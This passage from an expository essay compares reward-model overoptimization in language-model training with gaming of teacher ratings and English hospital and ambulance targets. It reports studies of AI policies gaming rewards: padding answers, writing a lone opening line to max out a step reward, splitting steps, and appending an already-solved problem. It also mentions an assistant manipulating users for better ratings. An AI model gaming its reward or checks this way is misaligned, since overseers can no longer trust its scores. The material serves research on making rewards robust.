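The 25 models performed about equally well on ordinary test data. On summaries of Reddit posts, for example, the largest ones agreed with human preferences 71.4% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But on both Reddit summaries and responses from a helpful assistant, two reward models with different pretraining disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 responses was best. Models that shared their pretraining tended to overrate the same responses. Ordinary test data is therefore of little use for predicting whether reward models will make the same errors once a policy starts to exploit them.

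Ensembles with different pretraining did better. With the largest models and best-of-*n* sampling, a still larger reward model preferred the chosen Reddit summary to one from the reference policy this often:

| Reward used to choose the summary | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Single reward model (average) | 85.3% |
| Five models, same pretraining | 87.3% |
| Five models, different pretraining | 90.0% |

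The rule for combining scores mattered less than it had for Coste and colleagues, and the plain mean was usually the best or close to it. In reinforcement learning, overoptimization was most common with single reward models and least common with ensembles whose members differed in pretraining.

The larger reward model was trained on the same human preferences as the ensembles, so it might have shared their errors. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore also used PaLM 2, a general language model not trained on the preference data, as a judge. Its ratings confirmed the advantage of ensembles but showed more reward hacking during reinforcement learning than the larger reward model's scores had.

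The team then looked for particular tricks that survived even in the ensembles with different pretraining, and found five:

- **Lists.** The share of the assistant's answers in list form rose from about 8% in the human preference data to roughly 50%.
- **Length.** Summaries of Reddit posts became twice as long.
- **Copying.** The longest sequence of characters that a summary shared with the original post also doubled.
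- **Brevity.** When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries of news articles became much shorter.
- **Vagueness.** Those news summaries also left out numbers, presumably because a summary without figures cannot get them wrong.

Eisenstein and colleagues attribute all five to errors that the members shared. These errors did not all come from human raters. Raters preferred slightly longer summaries, and training greatly exaggerated that preference. But lists were equally common in the answers raters preferred and the ones they rejected, so the raters had given the reward models no obvious reason to favor lists. The paper's explanation is that a policy can move so far from the training data that all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong direction, and so agree when they ought to disagree.

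### Why the judges' scores cannot reveal a shared error

Two papers from 2026 turn this observation into theorems. Afrin and Shihab split each judge's error into a shared part *c* and an individual part *u*. If the parts are independent and the judges are otherwise alike, the variance of the average error and the expected disagreement among the judges are

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar e) = \mathrm{Var}(c) + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{J}, \qquad E[\text{disagreement}] = \frac{J-1}{J}\,\mathrm{Var}(u)$$

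Error that all the reward models in an ensemble share does not show up in their disagreement. The models can all agree and be badly wrong, or they can disagree a great deal while their average is accurate.

More data from the same judges would not help. Suppose five judges all give a padded answer 8 and a concise one 6. The padded answer may be two points better, or the answers may be equally good and every judge overrates padding by two points. The scores are the same either way. Afrin and Shihab prove that this holds in general, because any shared error could equally well be a difference in true quality. Telling the two apart requires either further assumptions or an anchor, a measure of quality from outside the ensemble.

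Searching for high scores makes the remaining error more harmful. If a developer picks the highest-scoring of *K* responses, and the average error has variance *v* and light tails, the chosen response's score exceeds its true quality on average by at most

$$\sqrt{2v\log K}$$

With σ² = 1, this limit is 3.03 for one judge and 100 responses, and 3.07 for fifty judges with a correlation of 0.5 and 10,000 responses. The benefit of 49 extra judges disappears if the developer uses them to search 100 times as many responses. Typical results are better than these upper limits. In simulations with normally distributed errors, the excess was never more than 56% of its limit, because the winning response usually has some real merit as well as a lucky error.

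The result for training with a KL penalty is similar. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) treats the members of an ensemble as independent draws from all the reward models a given training procedure could produce. As the ensemble grows, the policy's expected gold reward approaches that of a policy trained on the average of all those possible models, and the remaining gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n* for *n* members. A large ensemble is therefore nearly as good as the gold reward if that average is correct, but it reliably produces a policy that pads if the training procedure tends to produce reward models that overrate padded answers. At β = 0.25, for example, if every member overrates padded answers by one point, the odds of a padded answer are about 55 times higher than under an accurate reward, regardless of the ensemble's size.

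An outside anchor has its own errors, and the calculation can count them as faults in the ensemble. Comparing five judges with one noisy anchor makes all five appear to err together whenever the anchor is wrong. Afrin and Shihab show that two anchors solve this problem if their errors are unrelated to each other and to the judges' errors. Like Campbell and Fiske, they recommend combining different methods, such as an exact check and a separate AI judge in this case.

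Such anchors are hard to find. Afrin and Shihab compared two AI judges from different model families and found that their scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on grade-school mathematics and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. At least one of the judges must be poor at assessing the quality of open-ended answers, where developers most need an anchor because no exact check exists.

In tests with real models, Afrin and Shihab found that four judges reduced the error variance only about as much as one and a half independent judges would, which implies an average correlation of about 0.56 by the formula above. The true figure may be lower, since they measured the errors against a single AI judge, whose own mistakes would look like errors the four judges shared. In a separate test on mathematics, five judges picked a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than one judge did on average, and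 their scores were less inflated. None of the more elaborate ways of combining the scores clearly picked better answers than the plain mean. But the model that wrote the answers was right only 3% of the time, so the test might have missed modest differences.

### Combined ratings of teachers

The Measures of Effective Teaching (MET) project, which the Gates Foundation funded, is one of the largest attempts to combine different kinds of indicators of job performance. About 3,000 American teachers volunteered. Researchers measured their pupils' progress on state tests, asked the pupils about their lessons, and had trained observers score videos of the teaching. Pupils also took tests with harder, open-ended questions.

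These methods have different weaknesses. A teacher can raise test scores by drilling pupils on likely questions, but an observer may notice the drilling, and pupils may complain that lessons are dull. An observer may overrate a lively lesson that teaches pupils little, but such a lesson is less likely to inflate their test scores.

According to the MET project's *Ensuring Fair and Reliable Measures of Effective Teaching* (2013), combined ratings were more stable from year to year than ratings based on test progress alone. The project also found that adding a second observer improved reliability much more than having the first score another lesson, because scores varied more between observers than between lessons. The variance formula predicts this, because an observer's tastes affect her scores on both lessons, making her errors highly correlated.

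To check that the ratings did not just identify teachers with easier pupils, the project rated teachers in one year and randomly assigned classes to them in the next. J-PAL, a research center that promotes randomized trials, reports that a one-unit difference in predicted effectiveness corresponded to a difference of 0.96 units in actual achievement on the state tests. On the additional tests, the figure was 0.66. One possible reason for the gap is that the ratings partly captured skill at preparing pupils for the state tests in particular.

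The experiment had a serious flaw because many pupils did not stay with the teachers the researchers had assigned them to, and other pupils and teachers did not take part at all. Rothstein and Mathis (2013) pointed this out when they examined the project's final papers in *Review of Have We Identified Effective Teachers?*, written for NEPC, an education policy center at the University of Colorado. In their view, the flaw prevented a conclusive answer.

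Combining the measures also required a decision about what good teaching is. Mihaly, McCaffrey and colleagues (2013), in *A Composite Estimator of Effective Teaching*, found that all the indicators shared a common component, but that tests, observations and pupil surveys also differed substantially in ways that persisted from class to class. Roughly equal weights captured the common component best. Predicting any one outcome best required putting most of the weight on the matching indicator, so a district that cared only about state test scores would do best to rely mainly on past state test scores. The MET project favored giving those scores a third to a half of the weight. The resulting ratings predicted state test results nearly as well as ratings dominated by past scores did, and results on the harder tests somewhat better.

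These findings concern how well combined ratings measured volunteers in a research project. Ridgway's doubt was about what happens when people have to work toward multiple measures, and a second Gates Foundation program provides some evidence on that. From 2009, three school districts and four charter school networks rated teachers by combining classroom observations with pupils' progress. They used the ratings, to varying degrees, in decisions about hiring, tenure, dismissal, training and pay. Stecher, Holtzman and colleagues (2018) evaluated the program over six years for the research organization RAND in *Improving Teaching Effectiveness*. They found that the schools had introduced the ratings successfully but had not met their goals for pupils. With minor exceptions, achievement and dropout rates by 2014–15 were not dramatically better than at similar schools outside the program.

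Some critics thought this verdict was too kind. *The Gates Effective Teaching Initiative Fails to Improve Student Outcomes* (Jay P. Greene's Blog, 2018) argues that the detailed results were generally "null to negative". RAND's report, quoted in *Gates’ Teacher Effectiveness Initiative Fell Short, Study Finds* (Valdosta State University), suggests that the program may have failed because it "succeeded more at measuring teaching effectiveness than at using the information".

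The evaluation tested a whole package of reforms, and no group of schools used the same rewards with a single indicator, so it cannot isolate the effect of using several indicators. The comparison schools may also have been changing in similar ways, since Mihaly and colleagues note that 32 states had revised their teacher evaluation policies by October 2011. RAND lists state policy changes, incomplete implementation, too little time and a flawed theory among the possible explanations for the result. The result is still a warning for machine learning, because a more valid measure does not by itself improve the work. However, a school has to find a way to turn better ratings into better teaching, whereas reinforcement learning changes the policy's behavior directly.

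### What different reward signals would look like

By Campbell and Fiske's standard, an ensemble of reward models that differ only in their seeds is a single method repeated, so agreement among its members is evidence of reliability. Different pretraining makes the members somewhat less alike, but Eisenstein and colleagues' models still shared an architecture, a kind of text and a set of human judgements. By contrast, the MET project chose a test, an observer and a survey because each could reveal something the others did not.

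For a chatbot that gives medical advice, a comparable set might contain a reward model trained on patients' preferences, an automatic check of doses against a drug reference, and doctors' judgements of whether an answer misses a warning sign. A long, reassuring answer might impress patients, but it would still fail the dose check if the dose were wrong. All three signals should measure the same thing, the soundness of the advice. Adding a reward for correct formatting to a reward for correct answers, as Ackermann and colleagues did, serves a different purpose, because correct formatting is a second aim rather than another measure of correctness.

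A developer could also use Campbell and Fiske's check for measures that correlate with the wrong things. She could have a reward model and a group of doctors each score the same answers for accuracy and for politeness. If the reward model's accuracy scores correlated more strongly with its own politeness scores than with the doctors' accuracy scores, she would have good reason to distrust them, as with the 1934 ratings of honesty. She would need to repeat the check on answers from the trained policy, because training can shift the answers toward ones where the errors coincide.

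Different signals are harder to combine than copies of one model. Taking the lowest of three scores makes sense only if the scores are on a common scale, and a dose check that gives 0 or 1 is not on the same scale as a preference score. Even ordinary reward models have this problem, because standard training constrains only the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt. One model may therefore score every response to a prompt ten points higher than another does. Eisenstein and colleagues had to add a training term that pulled the scores toward zero before they could compare scores across models.

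Some recent work makes the members of an ensemble more varied without changing the signal. Fu and Xue (2026), in *UMM-RM*, copied parts of one model into eight "experts", trained them on preference data so that they could specialize, and merged them into a single reward model. In reinforcement learning, their best versions generally earned higher gold rewards than ensembles of four models with different seeds, and took only as much computation to run as one model. But the gold reward still declined after its peak. The experts all came from the same model and learned from the same preferences. The larger model that supplied the gold reward also learned from those preferences, so the experiment could not detect an error that came from them.

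Afrin and Shihab drew their judges from three model families, which differ more than copies of one model trained with different seeds. However, neither of their two-judge panels mixed families, so they could not tell whether mixing helped. In 2025, He and colleagues came closer to multiple operationalism by using other reward models' scores to spot likely exploits in generated images, but their main reward was still a check of the objects in each picture.

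A direct test would train one policy on five reward models that differ only in their random seeds and another on a few signals of different kinds, at the same total cost. Researchers would then score both policies with a measure that neither had trained on. They would also have to decide how to spend the money, since a doctor's judgement costs far more than a reward model's score, and the policy trained with the ensemble could therefore use many more responses.

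## Experiments on judging the steps or the result

Most of the reward models in these experiments scored a finished answer, but a developer can instead reward each step that leads to it. People who measure health care have argued over a similar choice for decades. They use terms from the physician Avedis Donabedian, who in 1966 divided indicators of quality into structure, process and outcome, according to *The year of transparency*. Structure is what a hospital has, such as doctors, beds and scanners. Process is what staff do for patients, such as ordering a scan or prescribing a drug. Outcome is what happens to the patients, including whether they recover.

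The four-hour share is a process indicator under this division because it measures how soon doctors saw patients, not whether the patients got better.

### Implementation fidelity

Program evaluators have their own reason to record process, which is to measure implementation fidelity, the degree to which staff delivered a program as designed. Suppose a city pays nurses to visit new mothers at home, and a year later the babies are no healthier than others. The visits may not help, or the nurses may have made very few of them. An evaluator who hasn't measured implementation fidelity can't tell which explanation is right.

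Suppose the visits would cut the share of babies who need hospital treatment from 20% to 14%, but only a quarter of the mothers get visits. The share for the whole group would fall only to 18.5%. A modest study would probably miss that difference, and the city might close a program that works. RAND's evaluators had a similar difficulty with the teacher ratings, because incomplete implementation was one possible explanation for the disappointing results.

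High fidelity doesn't make a program good. And if the nurses' funding depends on the number of visits, they can meet the plan with five-minute visits.

### The case for process indicators in health care

*Measuring the Quality of Medical Care*, an older review of the dispute, called the choice between process and outcome "a major unsettled issue" and placed Donabedian on the side of process. Jonathan Mant set out the arguments in *Process versus outcome indicators in the assessment of quality of health care* (2001). Two hospitals' outcomes may differ because of the quality of care, but also because of chance, how each hospital collects its data, the kind of patients it treats, or influences outside the hospital such as poverty and diet. Process indicators measure care directly and respond more to differences in its quality than outcomes do.

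To see how much chance matters, suppose a drug cuts the risk of dying after a heart attack from 12% to 9%. One hospital gives it to 90% of suitable patients and another to 60%, so their death rates are 9.3% and 10.2%. An evaluator would need about 17,000 patients from each hospital for an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. Comparing how often the hospitals give the drug would take only about 30 patients from each.

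A difference in patients can even reverse the ranking. If the second hospital's patients were slightly younger, so that 10.5% of them would die without the drug, and the drug still cut the risk by a quarter for those who received it, the hospital's death rate would be 8.9% and it would look better than the first hospital despite giving worse care.

Mant and Hicks (1995), in *Detecting differences in quality of care*, made this comparison for real heart attack treatment. *Assessing the quality of care*, a commentary in the same issue of the *BMJ*, interpreted their results as evidence that process indicators can quickly reveal small departures from good practice. It added that a hospital can learn what to change from these indicators, but not from a death rate.

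In *The Lancet* in 2004, Richard Lilford and colleagues argued that anyone who wants better care should measure whether staff follow clinical standards. They opposed outside bodies judging hospitals by league tables of outcomes, which they said are unfair to staff and encourage gaming.

Whether it is better to measure outcomes or process may depend on the scope of the evaluation. *Benchmarking Strategies for Measuring the Quality of Healthcare* considers outcomes more relevant to a broad view, such as a government's assessment of a region, and process more useful for judging a single hospital or doctor.

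### When the process does not lead to the outcome

The value of a process indicator depends on the evidence that the process helps patients. The *BMJ* commentary accepts that this evidence exists for clot-dissolving drugs after a heart attack, but notes that much of health care lacks it. *The future development of intensive care quality indicators* says nobody has yet proved that using quality indicators in intensive care improves patients' outcomes, and some indicators might do harm. For example, guidelines recommend pausing sedation, but a patient who wakes may pull out the breathing tube. Paying for each pause might cause more of these accidents while the hospital's indicator improved.

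Staff can also carry out a step in name only. If a hospital has to assess every elderly patient's risk of falling, a nurse can fill in the form in seconds and change nothing about the patient's care. The hospital would get a perfect score, but patients would fall as often as before. Outcomes also reflect skills that are hard to put on a checklist, so two surgeons can follow the same steps and get very different results.

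### Early experiments with step labels

In machine learning, outcome supervision rewards a model for its final answer, and process supervision rewards it for each step of its reasoning. The step rewards usually come from a process reward model, which developers train to predict whether each step is correct.

A developer can give every model the same problems, so differences like those between patients are not an issue here. Step rewards are attractive because they contain more information. If a model makes one mistake in a twenty-step solution, checking the final answer doesn't show where the mistake was, and a model that never reaches the right answer learns nothing from such checks.

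Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, demonstrated this second problem by training models to produce a particular film quotation. When they rewarded only the complete quotation, a model that already produced it about 3.5% of the time learned to do so reliably, but a smaller model that produced it about 0.5% of the time never did. They found that accurate partial credit can teach a model a behavior it almost never showed. For a mathematics problem, they gave credit for five components of the correct solution, which they could do only because they already knew the solution.

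Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) made the first thorough comparison of the two kinds of supervision in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. They trained a model with 70 billion parameters on grade-school math problems. One version learned from final answers alone, and another learned to imitate complete solutions that people had written. The two versions got nearly the same share of answers wrong, 23.5% and 22.3%. But when the answer was right, human raters found a faulty step in 19.8% of the first version's solutions and 11.4% of the second's. These step figures are rough because the raters often disagreed. One solution used the claim that a man "goes out 6 face masks every day" to reach the correct number of face masks.

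Uesato and colleagues also asked people to mark the first major mistake in each of 1,560 solutions, which gave them 9,856 step labels. They trained one reward model on these labels and another only on whether each solution's final answer was right. Used to select among 96 solutions to each problem, the two performed almost equally well:

| Training of the reward model | Wrong final answers | Faulty steps among correct answers |
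|---|---|---|
| Final answers | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Step labels | 14.1% | 3.5% |

The reward model trained on final answers had apparently also learned to judge steps. Its predictions agreed with the step labels 85% of the time but with the final-answer labels only 77% of the time, perhaps because it is easier to spot a bad step than to work out the answer. Uesato and colleagues warned that mathematics may be a special case, since bad reasoning there seldom leads to a right answer. Elsewhere, bad behavior can improve the result, as when an assistant gets higher satisfaction ratings by manipulating its users.

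*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), a larger study at OpenAI, found a clear advantage for step labels. The researchers used the harder problems of the MATH dataset and collected about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. Their process reward model scored a solution by multiplying the probabilities that each step was correct. Given 1,860 solutions to each problem, it picked one with the right answer for 78.2% of 500 test problems. On 234 questions from recent exams, with 100 solutions to each, it succeeded 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained on final answers and 61.3% for a majority vote.

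Those two reward models were trained on different data, so the team also trained smaller ones on identical solutions, using labels from the large process reward model. The models trained on step labels still performed better at every amount of data tested. The team suggests that Uesato and colleagues saw little difference between the two methods because they had too few step labels.

Lightman and colleagues called process supervision "inherently safer" because it directly rewards reasoning that people endorse. But they did not train the model that wrote the solutions, so it could not learn to exploit the process reward model's errors.

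### Why DeepSeek avoided process reward models

The Chinese company DeepSeek chose outcome supervision for its best-known reasoning model. The first version described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) was rewarded only for giving the correct final answer and following a required format. During training, its accuracy on the AIME, an American high-school math competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The finished model solved 97.3% of the 500 test problems that Lightman and colleagues had used, without generating many solutions to each problem and choosing among them.

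DeepSeek did not use learned reward models to judge either outcomes or steps in reasoning tasks. The company had found that such models are open to reward hacking in large-scale training, and retraining them would have required more computation and complicated the work. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) lists DeepSeek's other objections to process reward models, which judge steps: it is hard to define a step in general reasoning and hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct. DeepSeek also wrote that using a model to judge steps "inevitably leads to reward hacking".

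Because DeepSeek had not judged the reasoning process in training, the first version's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek then added a reward for the proportion of words in the intended language. This is a crude process reward, but it requires only a simple count, not a learned judge. In a test on a smaller model, it kept the language consistent but slightly reduced coding performance.

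### How models game step rewards

Later experiments show how easily a model can exploit a process reward. Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on AIME problems, using only the scores of a process reward model as the reward. With the Skywork process reward model, the reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 4%. With one from the Qwen family, the reward reached its maximum of 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. The trained model had learned to write a single line announcing that it would solve the problem step by step, and then stop. The line contained no mistakes, so the process reward model had nothing to penalize.

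The policy trained with Skywork wrote elaborate but flawed solutions. To find out how much of its reward came from style, Tiwari and colleagues had its solutions to new problems reworded without changing the mathematics. Rewording lowered the average score from 0.64 to 0.47. The average before training was 0.25, so style accounted for 43% of the gain. The policy was small for such hard problems and might have solved few of them under any reward, but that doesn't explain why its scores rose so much.

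The policy learned to game the Qwen model's reward completely, though ordinary tests had given little warning of this. Rewording normal solutions had changed both models' scores by less than 0.1 in most cases. The team had also searched for strings of text that would raise the scores of flawed solutions. The best string raised the score from a small Skywork model from 0.24 to 0.95 but did not raise Qwen's.

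In Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, the form of the gaming depended on how the team turned step judgements into a reward. One version combined the share of correct steps with the judge's verdict on the whole solution:

$$r = 0.4\,\frac{k}{n} + 0.6\,y$$

Here *k* of the *n* steps are correct, and *y* is 1 if the judge accepts the solution and 0 if not. A rejected solution with three correct steps out of four earns 0.30. If the model splits the three correct steps into 39, so that 39 out of 40 are correct, the solution earns 0.39 with the same mistake. Models trained on this reward broke simple operations into many tiny steps. Under another formula, which divided each step's reward by the number of steps, models put the whole solution into one step. When there were no rules about format, models added an unrelated problem that they had already solved, and the judge gave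 full marks for that problem instead of the assigned one.

A made-up example shows why changing the formula is not enough. Suppose a judge gives a probability of 0.95 to each sound step, 0.2 to a false one and 0.99 to a harmless opening line. The table compares three common ways of scoring a response.

| Response | Share of correct steps | Product of probabilities | Lowest probability | Right answer? |
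|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound solution in 10 steps | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.95 | Yes |
| Four steps, one of them false | 0.75 | 0.17 | 0.20 | No |
| The same, padded to 40 steps | 0.98 | 0.03 | 0.20 | No |
| Opening line only | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | No |

Padding a solution can raise its share of correct steps, and shortening it can raise the product. The opening line scores at least as high as the sound solution on all three measures.

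Step rewards can also fail outside mathematics. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes training a model to judge responses, with a process reward for writing critiques similar to human ones. Late in training, the model repeated identical critiques, which raised the process reward while the outcome reward fell.

### Combining step scores with a final check

Tiwari and colleagues recommend combining process supervision with a check of the outcome. The simplest combination counts the step score only if the final answer is right. Under this rule, every response in the table except the sound solution would receive no reward. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes a similar method for programming, Posterior-GRPO, which makes the reward for reasoning depend on the result of running the code.

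This rule removes most of the reason to game the steps, but it also removes the feedback on failed attempts, where partial credit helped most in Clay and colleagues' experiments. A developer therefore has to give up some of the extra information for safety.

Rahman and colleagues found a compromise that needs no answer key during training. Their judge gives reasons for accepting or rejecting each step, then a verdict on the whole solution. Only the verdict counts as the reward, and only if the solution contains a single answer with nothing after it. A 7-billion-parameter policy trained this way averaged 47.4% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 43.9% for one trained with an exact check of the final answer and 44.1% for one trained with a judge that labeled the steps without giving reasons.

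One possible reason the fallible judge beat the exact check is that a judge that examines the steps can reject a right answer reached by bad reasoning. The judge was also twice the size of the policy, so the policy may have gained some of the judge's greater ability.

The same team had some success using the step judgements directly. They ignored any step whose judgement conflicted with the overall verdict, so training neither punished correct steps in rejected solutions nor rewarded false steps in accepted ones. This raised the average on three of the benchmarks from 41.1% to 44.0%. But without a penalty for extra steps, models inflated the number of steps under this rule too.

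### What connects a step to the result

Both fields have found that a measure of steps is safe only to the extent that the steps are tied to the result. That connection is easier to check in mathematics, where a reader can see whether each line follows from the ones before it without knowing the answer in advance. If every line follows and the last one answers the question, the answer is right. (The lone opening line passes the first test but fails the second.) In medicine, a prescription alone doesn't show whether the drug works. Finding out usually takes clinical trials, and even a proven drug doesn't work for some patients.

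Some reasoning steps don't need a learned judge. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses programs to check whether each step meets a stated specification. A policy can't pass these checks by writing fluently, but it can still exploit anything the specification leaves out.

Even a valid written step may not be part of how the model reached its answer. Uesato and colleagues point out that most of the reasoning may happen inside the network, which also matters to anyone who checks a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehavior. A hospital has a similar problem when it measures how care was delivered from notes its own staff wrote.

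Agents' actions are more like clinical steps. Whether a coding agent was right to open a file may depend on what it finds there and does next, so a developer usually has to estimate the action's value from later results. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes one method for labeling reasoning steps, which is to let the model continue many times from the same point and count how often it succeeds. If 12 of 16 attempts succeed after a step, and only 4 of 16 succeed without it, the step probably helped.

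Testing a step this way resembles a small clinical trial, except that the developer can return to exactly the same situation and try again, which no doctor can do. But the test measures whether a step is followed by success, so an incorrect step can score well if the model often recovers from it. Yang and colleagues report evidence that labels made this way are often worse than human labels, and that the labels improve when only those confirmed by a second method are kept.

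## Evidence from English public-service targets

The UK's health services became a natural experiment in 1999, when the government handed control of services in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland to new administrations. England and these three countries all had long waits for treatment and went on to spend more. Only England publicly ranked its hospitals and punished the managers of the worst ones.

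From 2001 to 2005, the English scheme rated each hospital trust, an organization that runs one or more hospitals, from zero to three stars. About 50 measures counted toward the rating, but a few "key targets" mattered most, and six of the nine for hospitals concerned waiting times. Trusts with three stars gained some freedom from central control. Trusts with none got bad publicity, and their chief executives could lose their jobs. The health secretary called the first twelve zero-rated trusts the "dirty dozen", and six of their chief executives had left within the year. Bevan and Hamblin (2009) report in *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* that nurses at one zero-rated hospital asked for changing rooms because people accosted them in the street when they wore their uniforms.

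This was about as strong an incentive as a public service is likely to face. An economist would expect a large effect on whatever the government measured and some damage to what it didn't measure.

### What England reported

The targets had a large effect on measured waiting times. Bevan and Hood (2006) report in *What's measured is what matters* that by March 2003 almost no patients on England's waiting list for planned admissions had waited more than 12 months, compared with 10% in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland. In English emergency departments, the share of patients who stayed longer than four hours fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% in the spring of 2004, even though more patients were coming.

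Ambulance services are an especially useful case because all four countries adopted the same target, though at different times. Crews were to reach 75% of "category A" calls, which might be immediately life-threatening, within eight minutes. England met the target on average from 2003. Bevan and Hamblin found that the other three countries were still reaching fewer than 60% of these calls in time several years later. Wales responded to missing the target by lowering it to 65% and then to 60%.

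The ambulance figures within England also show what happened to work that counted for less. The table shows how many of the 31 or 32 services met each standard.

| Standard | Place in the star ratings | 2000–01 | 2001–02 | 2002–03 | 2003–04 | 2004–05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% of category A calls within 8 minutes | Key target | 3 | 13 | 17 | 22 | 26 |
| 95% of less urgent calls within 14 minutes (19 in rural areas) | Minor target, dropped in 2004 | 13 | 18 | 13 | 11 | 7 |
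| 75% of less urgent calls within 8 minutes | None | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The multitask model predicts this pattern. The government presumably wanted some of the shift, since a cardiac arrest should come before a broken wrist. But nobody had decided how much slower the response to a broken wrist should become.

### How staff gamed the targets

After finding that one ambulance service had "corrected" late response times to bring them under eight minutes, inspectors examined the data for every service in England. The number of calls normally falls gradually as response times increase, so there should be slightly fewer at eight and a half minutes than at seven and a half. In some services, the number jumped just below eight minutes and dropped sharply just above it. The inspectors used the trend between seven and eight minutes to predict how many calls should fall between eight and nine minutes,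 then compared the prediction with the recorded number. They found that about a third of services had altered times.

The method is cheap because it needs no second set of records. It also distinguishes gaming from sloppy recording. One service had a spike at every whole minute because its staff often rounded times to the nearest minute.

However, it can't detect a service that changes which calls count. Suppose a service reaches 60 of its 100 category A calls in time. If it downgrades 20 of the late ones, it has reached 60 out of 80, or 75%, and meets the target. The share of emergency calls that services put in category A ranged from under 10% to over 50%, which can't have reflected differences in how ill people were. Staff at many services alleged that colleagues were reclassifying calls, although the inspectors found hard evidence only once. Services also disagreed about when to start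 timing a response.

Hospitals had their own methods, which Bevan and Hood collected from inspectors, auditors, doctors' surveys and a parliamentary committee:

- Some emergency departments kept patients waiting in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours. Those ambulances could not answer other calls.
- Some brought in extra staff and cancelled operations during the period when officials were measuring waits.
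- One target required hospitals to find a bed within 12 hours for each emergency patient they admitted. Staff put trolleys in hallways and called them beds.
- Nine trusts had improperly adjusted their waiting lists, which affected nearly 6,000 patient records. In five of the nine, this came out only after pressure from outsiders.

In the worst case, a large hospital met its target for new eye patients without falsifying any records. It cancelled and delayed follow-up appointments, which had no target. Over two years, 25 patients lost their sight as a result, and that is probably an undercount.

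Patients' own accounts provide a rough check on the four-hour figures. In 2004/05 the official share of patients who spent less than four hours in emergency departments was 96%, but only 77% of patients in a national survey said that they had, up from 69% two years earlier. By that measure care did get faster, but the official figure exaggerated how fast it had become. The survey served much the same purpose as the gold reward in an overoptimization experiment, though patients can misremember how long they waited.

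### Dials, tin-openers and four kinds of provider

Bevan and Hood argue that a regime like this assumes that the measured part of the work can stand for the whole and that few people will game the measures. To examine the first assumption, they borrow a distinction from earlier writers on performance indicators. A few indicators are "dials", which give a reading that a manager can act on, but most are "tin-openers", which only show that there is something to investigate.

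A surgeon's death rate can show where to investigate, but it doesn't directly measure performance. Death rates in surgery are around 2%, so a surgeon who does 100 operations a year would expect two deaths, and one more raises the rate by half. A hospital may learn something by investigating the extra death, but punishing the surgeon for it may teach surgeons to avoid risky patients. Waiting-time figures can also be unreliable, even though they look much more like direct measures of performance. Auditors spot-checked waiting-list figures at 41 trusts in 2002 and found errors at 19 and deliberate misreporting at three.

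For the second assumption, Bevan and Hood sort providers by motive. "Saints" report their own failures, as St George's hospital in London did in 2000 when it suspended its heart and lung transplants after a run of bad results. "Honest triers" neither volunteer nor disguise their failures. Bevan and Hood's example is the Bristol hospital where far too many children died after heart surgery in the 1990s and staff did not try to hide the deaths. "Reactive gamers" share the government's aims but will game a target if they have a reason and an opportunity. When the government wanted family doctors to see patients within 48 hours, some practices stopped taking bookings more than 48 hours ahead. "Rational maniacs", such as Harold Shipman, a family doctor who murdered at least 215 patients, reject the aims altogether and falsify data to hide what they are doing.

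Targets are safe if most providers are saints or honest triers and remain so, but Bevan and Hood doubted that they would. An honest manager who loses a star to a dishonest neighbor has a reason to start gaming too, so gaming can spread. Their evidence could not show how common each type of provider was. In the studies they cite, between 7% and 33% of organizations had gamed a measure, but each study looked for one kind of gaming and would have missed the others.

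There were no better figures because nobody was systematically checking the data. Much of it came from the organizations the government was rating, and evidence of gaming emerged by accident from inquiries into other matters. Bevan and Hood call this lack of checking the "audit hole". They suggest that it may have suited the government, which wanted to announce shorter waits and had little to gain from asking how hospitals had achieved them. Soviet ministries had the same interest in the factories they supervised, and often knowingly allowed the gaming.

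### Whether the gains were real

Bevan and Hamblin estimate that the most dramatic "corrections" to ambulance response times added at most six percentage points to a service's category A figure, while reported performance had risen by up to 20 points since 1999. Discounting these corrections therefore leaves most of the improvement. The estimate covers only altered times, not any gain from reclassifying calls or starting the clock late.

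It is less certain whether patients benefited as much. The government had justified the target by claiming that meeting it could save 1,800 lives a year among people under 75 who had heart attacks. That estimate came from the relationship between response times and survival before anyone had a reason to manipulate either, and shortening a recorded time after the event does not save lives. Bevan and Hamblin suggested also recording how often crews restarted a patient's heart, because it would be suspicious if response times improved and that figure did not change.

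For planned operations, the best evidence comes from comparisons with Scotland. Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2007), in *Did ‘targets and terror’ Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?*, used a method called difference-in-differences. If *E* is the English figure and *S* the Scottish one, the estimated effect of the policy is

$$(E_{\text{after}} - E_{\text{before}}) - (S_{\text{after}} - S_{\text{before}})$$

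Subtracting the Scottish change removes the effect of anything that influenced both countries equally, such as a new surgical technique. By this estimate, the policy cut the share of patients on the list who had waited more than six months by about 20% and the share who had waited more than 12 months by about 60%.

The Scottish figures were difficult to use because the published waiting list left out some patients, such as those who had turned down an appointment or whose cases doctors considered a low priority. These exclusions removed 28% of the people waiting in December 2002. On the published figures, almost no one in Scotland waited more than a year, so Scotland appeared to have met its own guarantee. Propper and colleagues added the excluded patients back and found that it had not. England did better than Scotland on either version of the data. But weak incentives do not guarantee accurate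 records, since Scottish managers faced little punishment for long waits and the published figures were still misleading.

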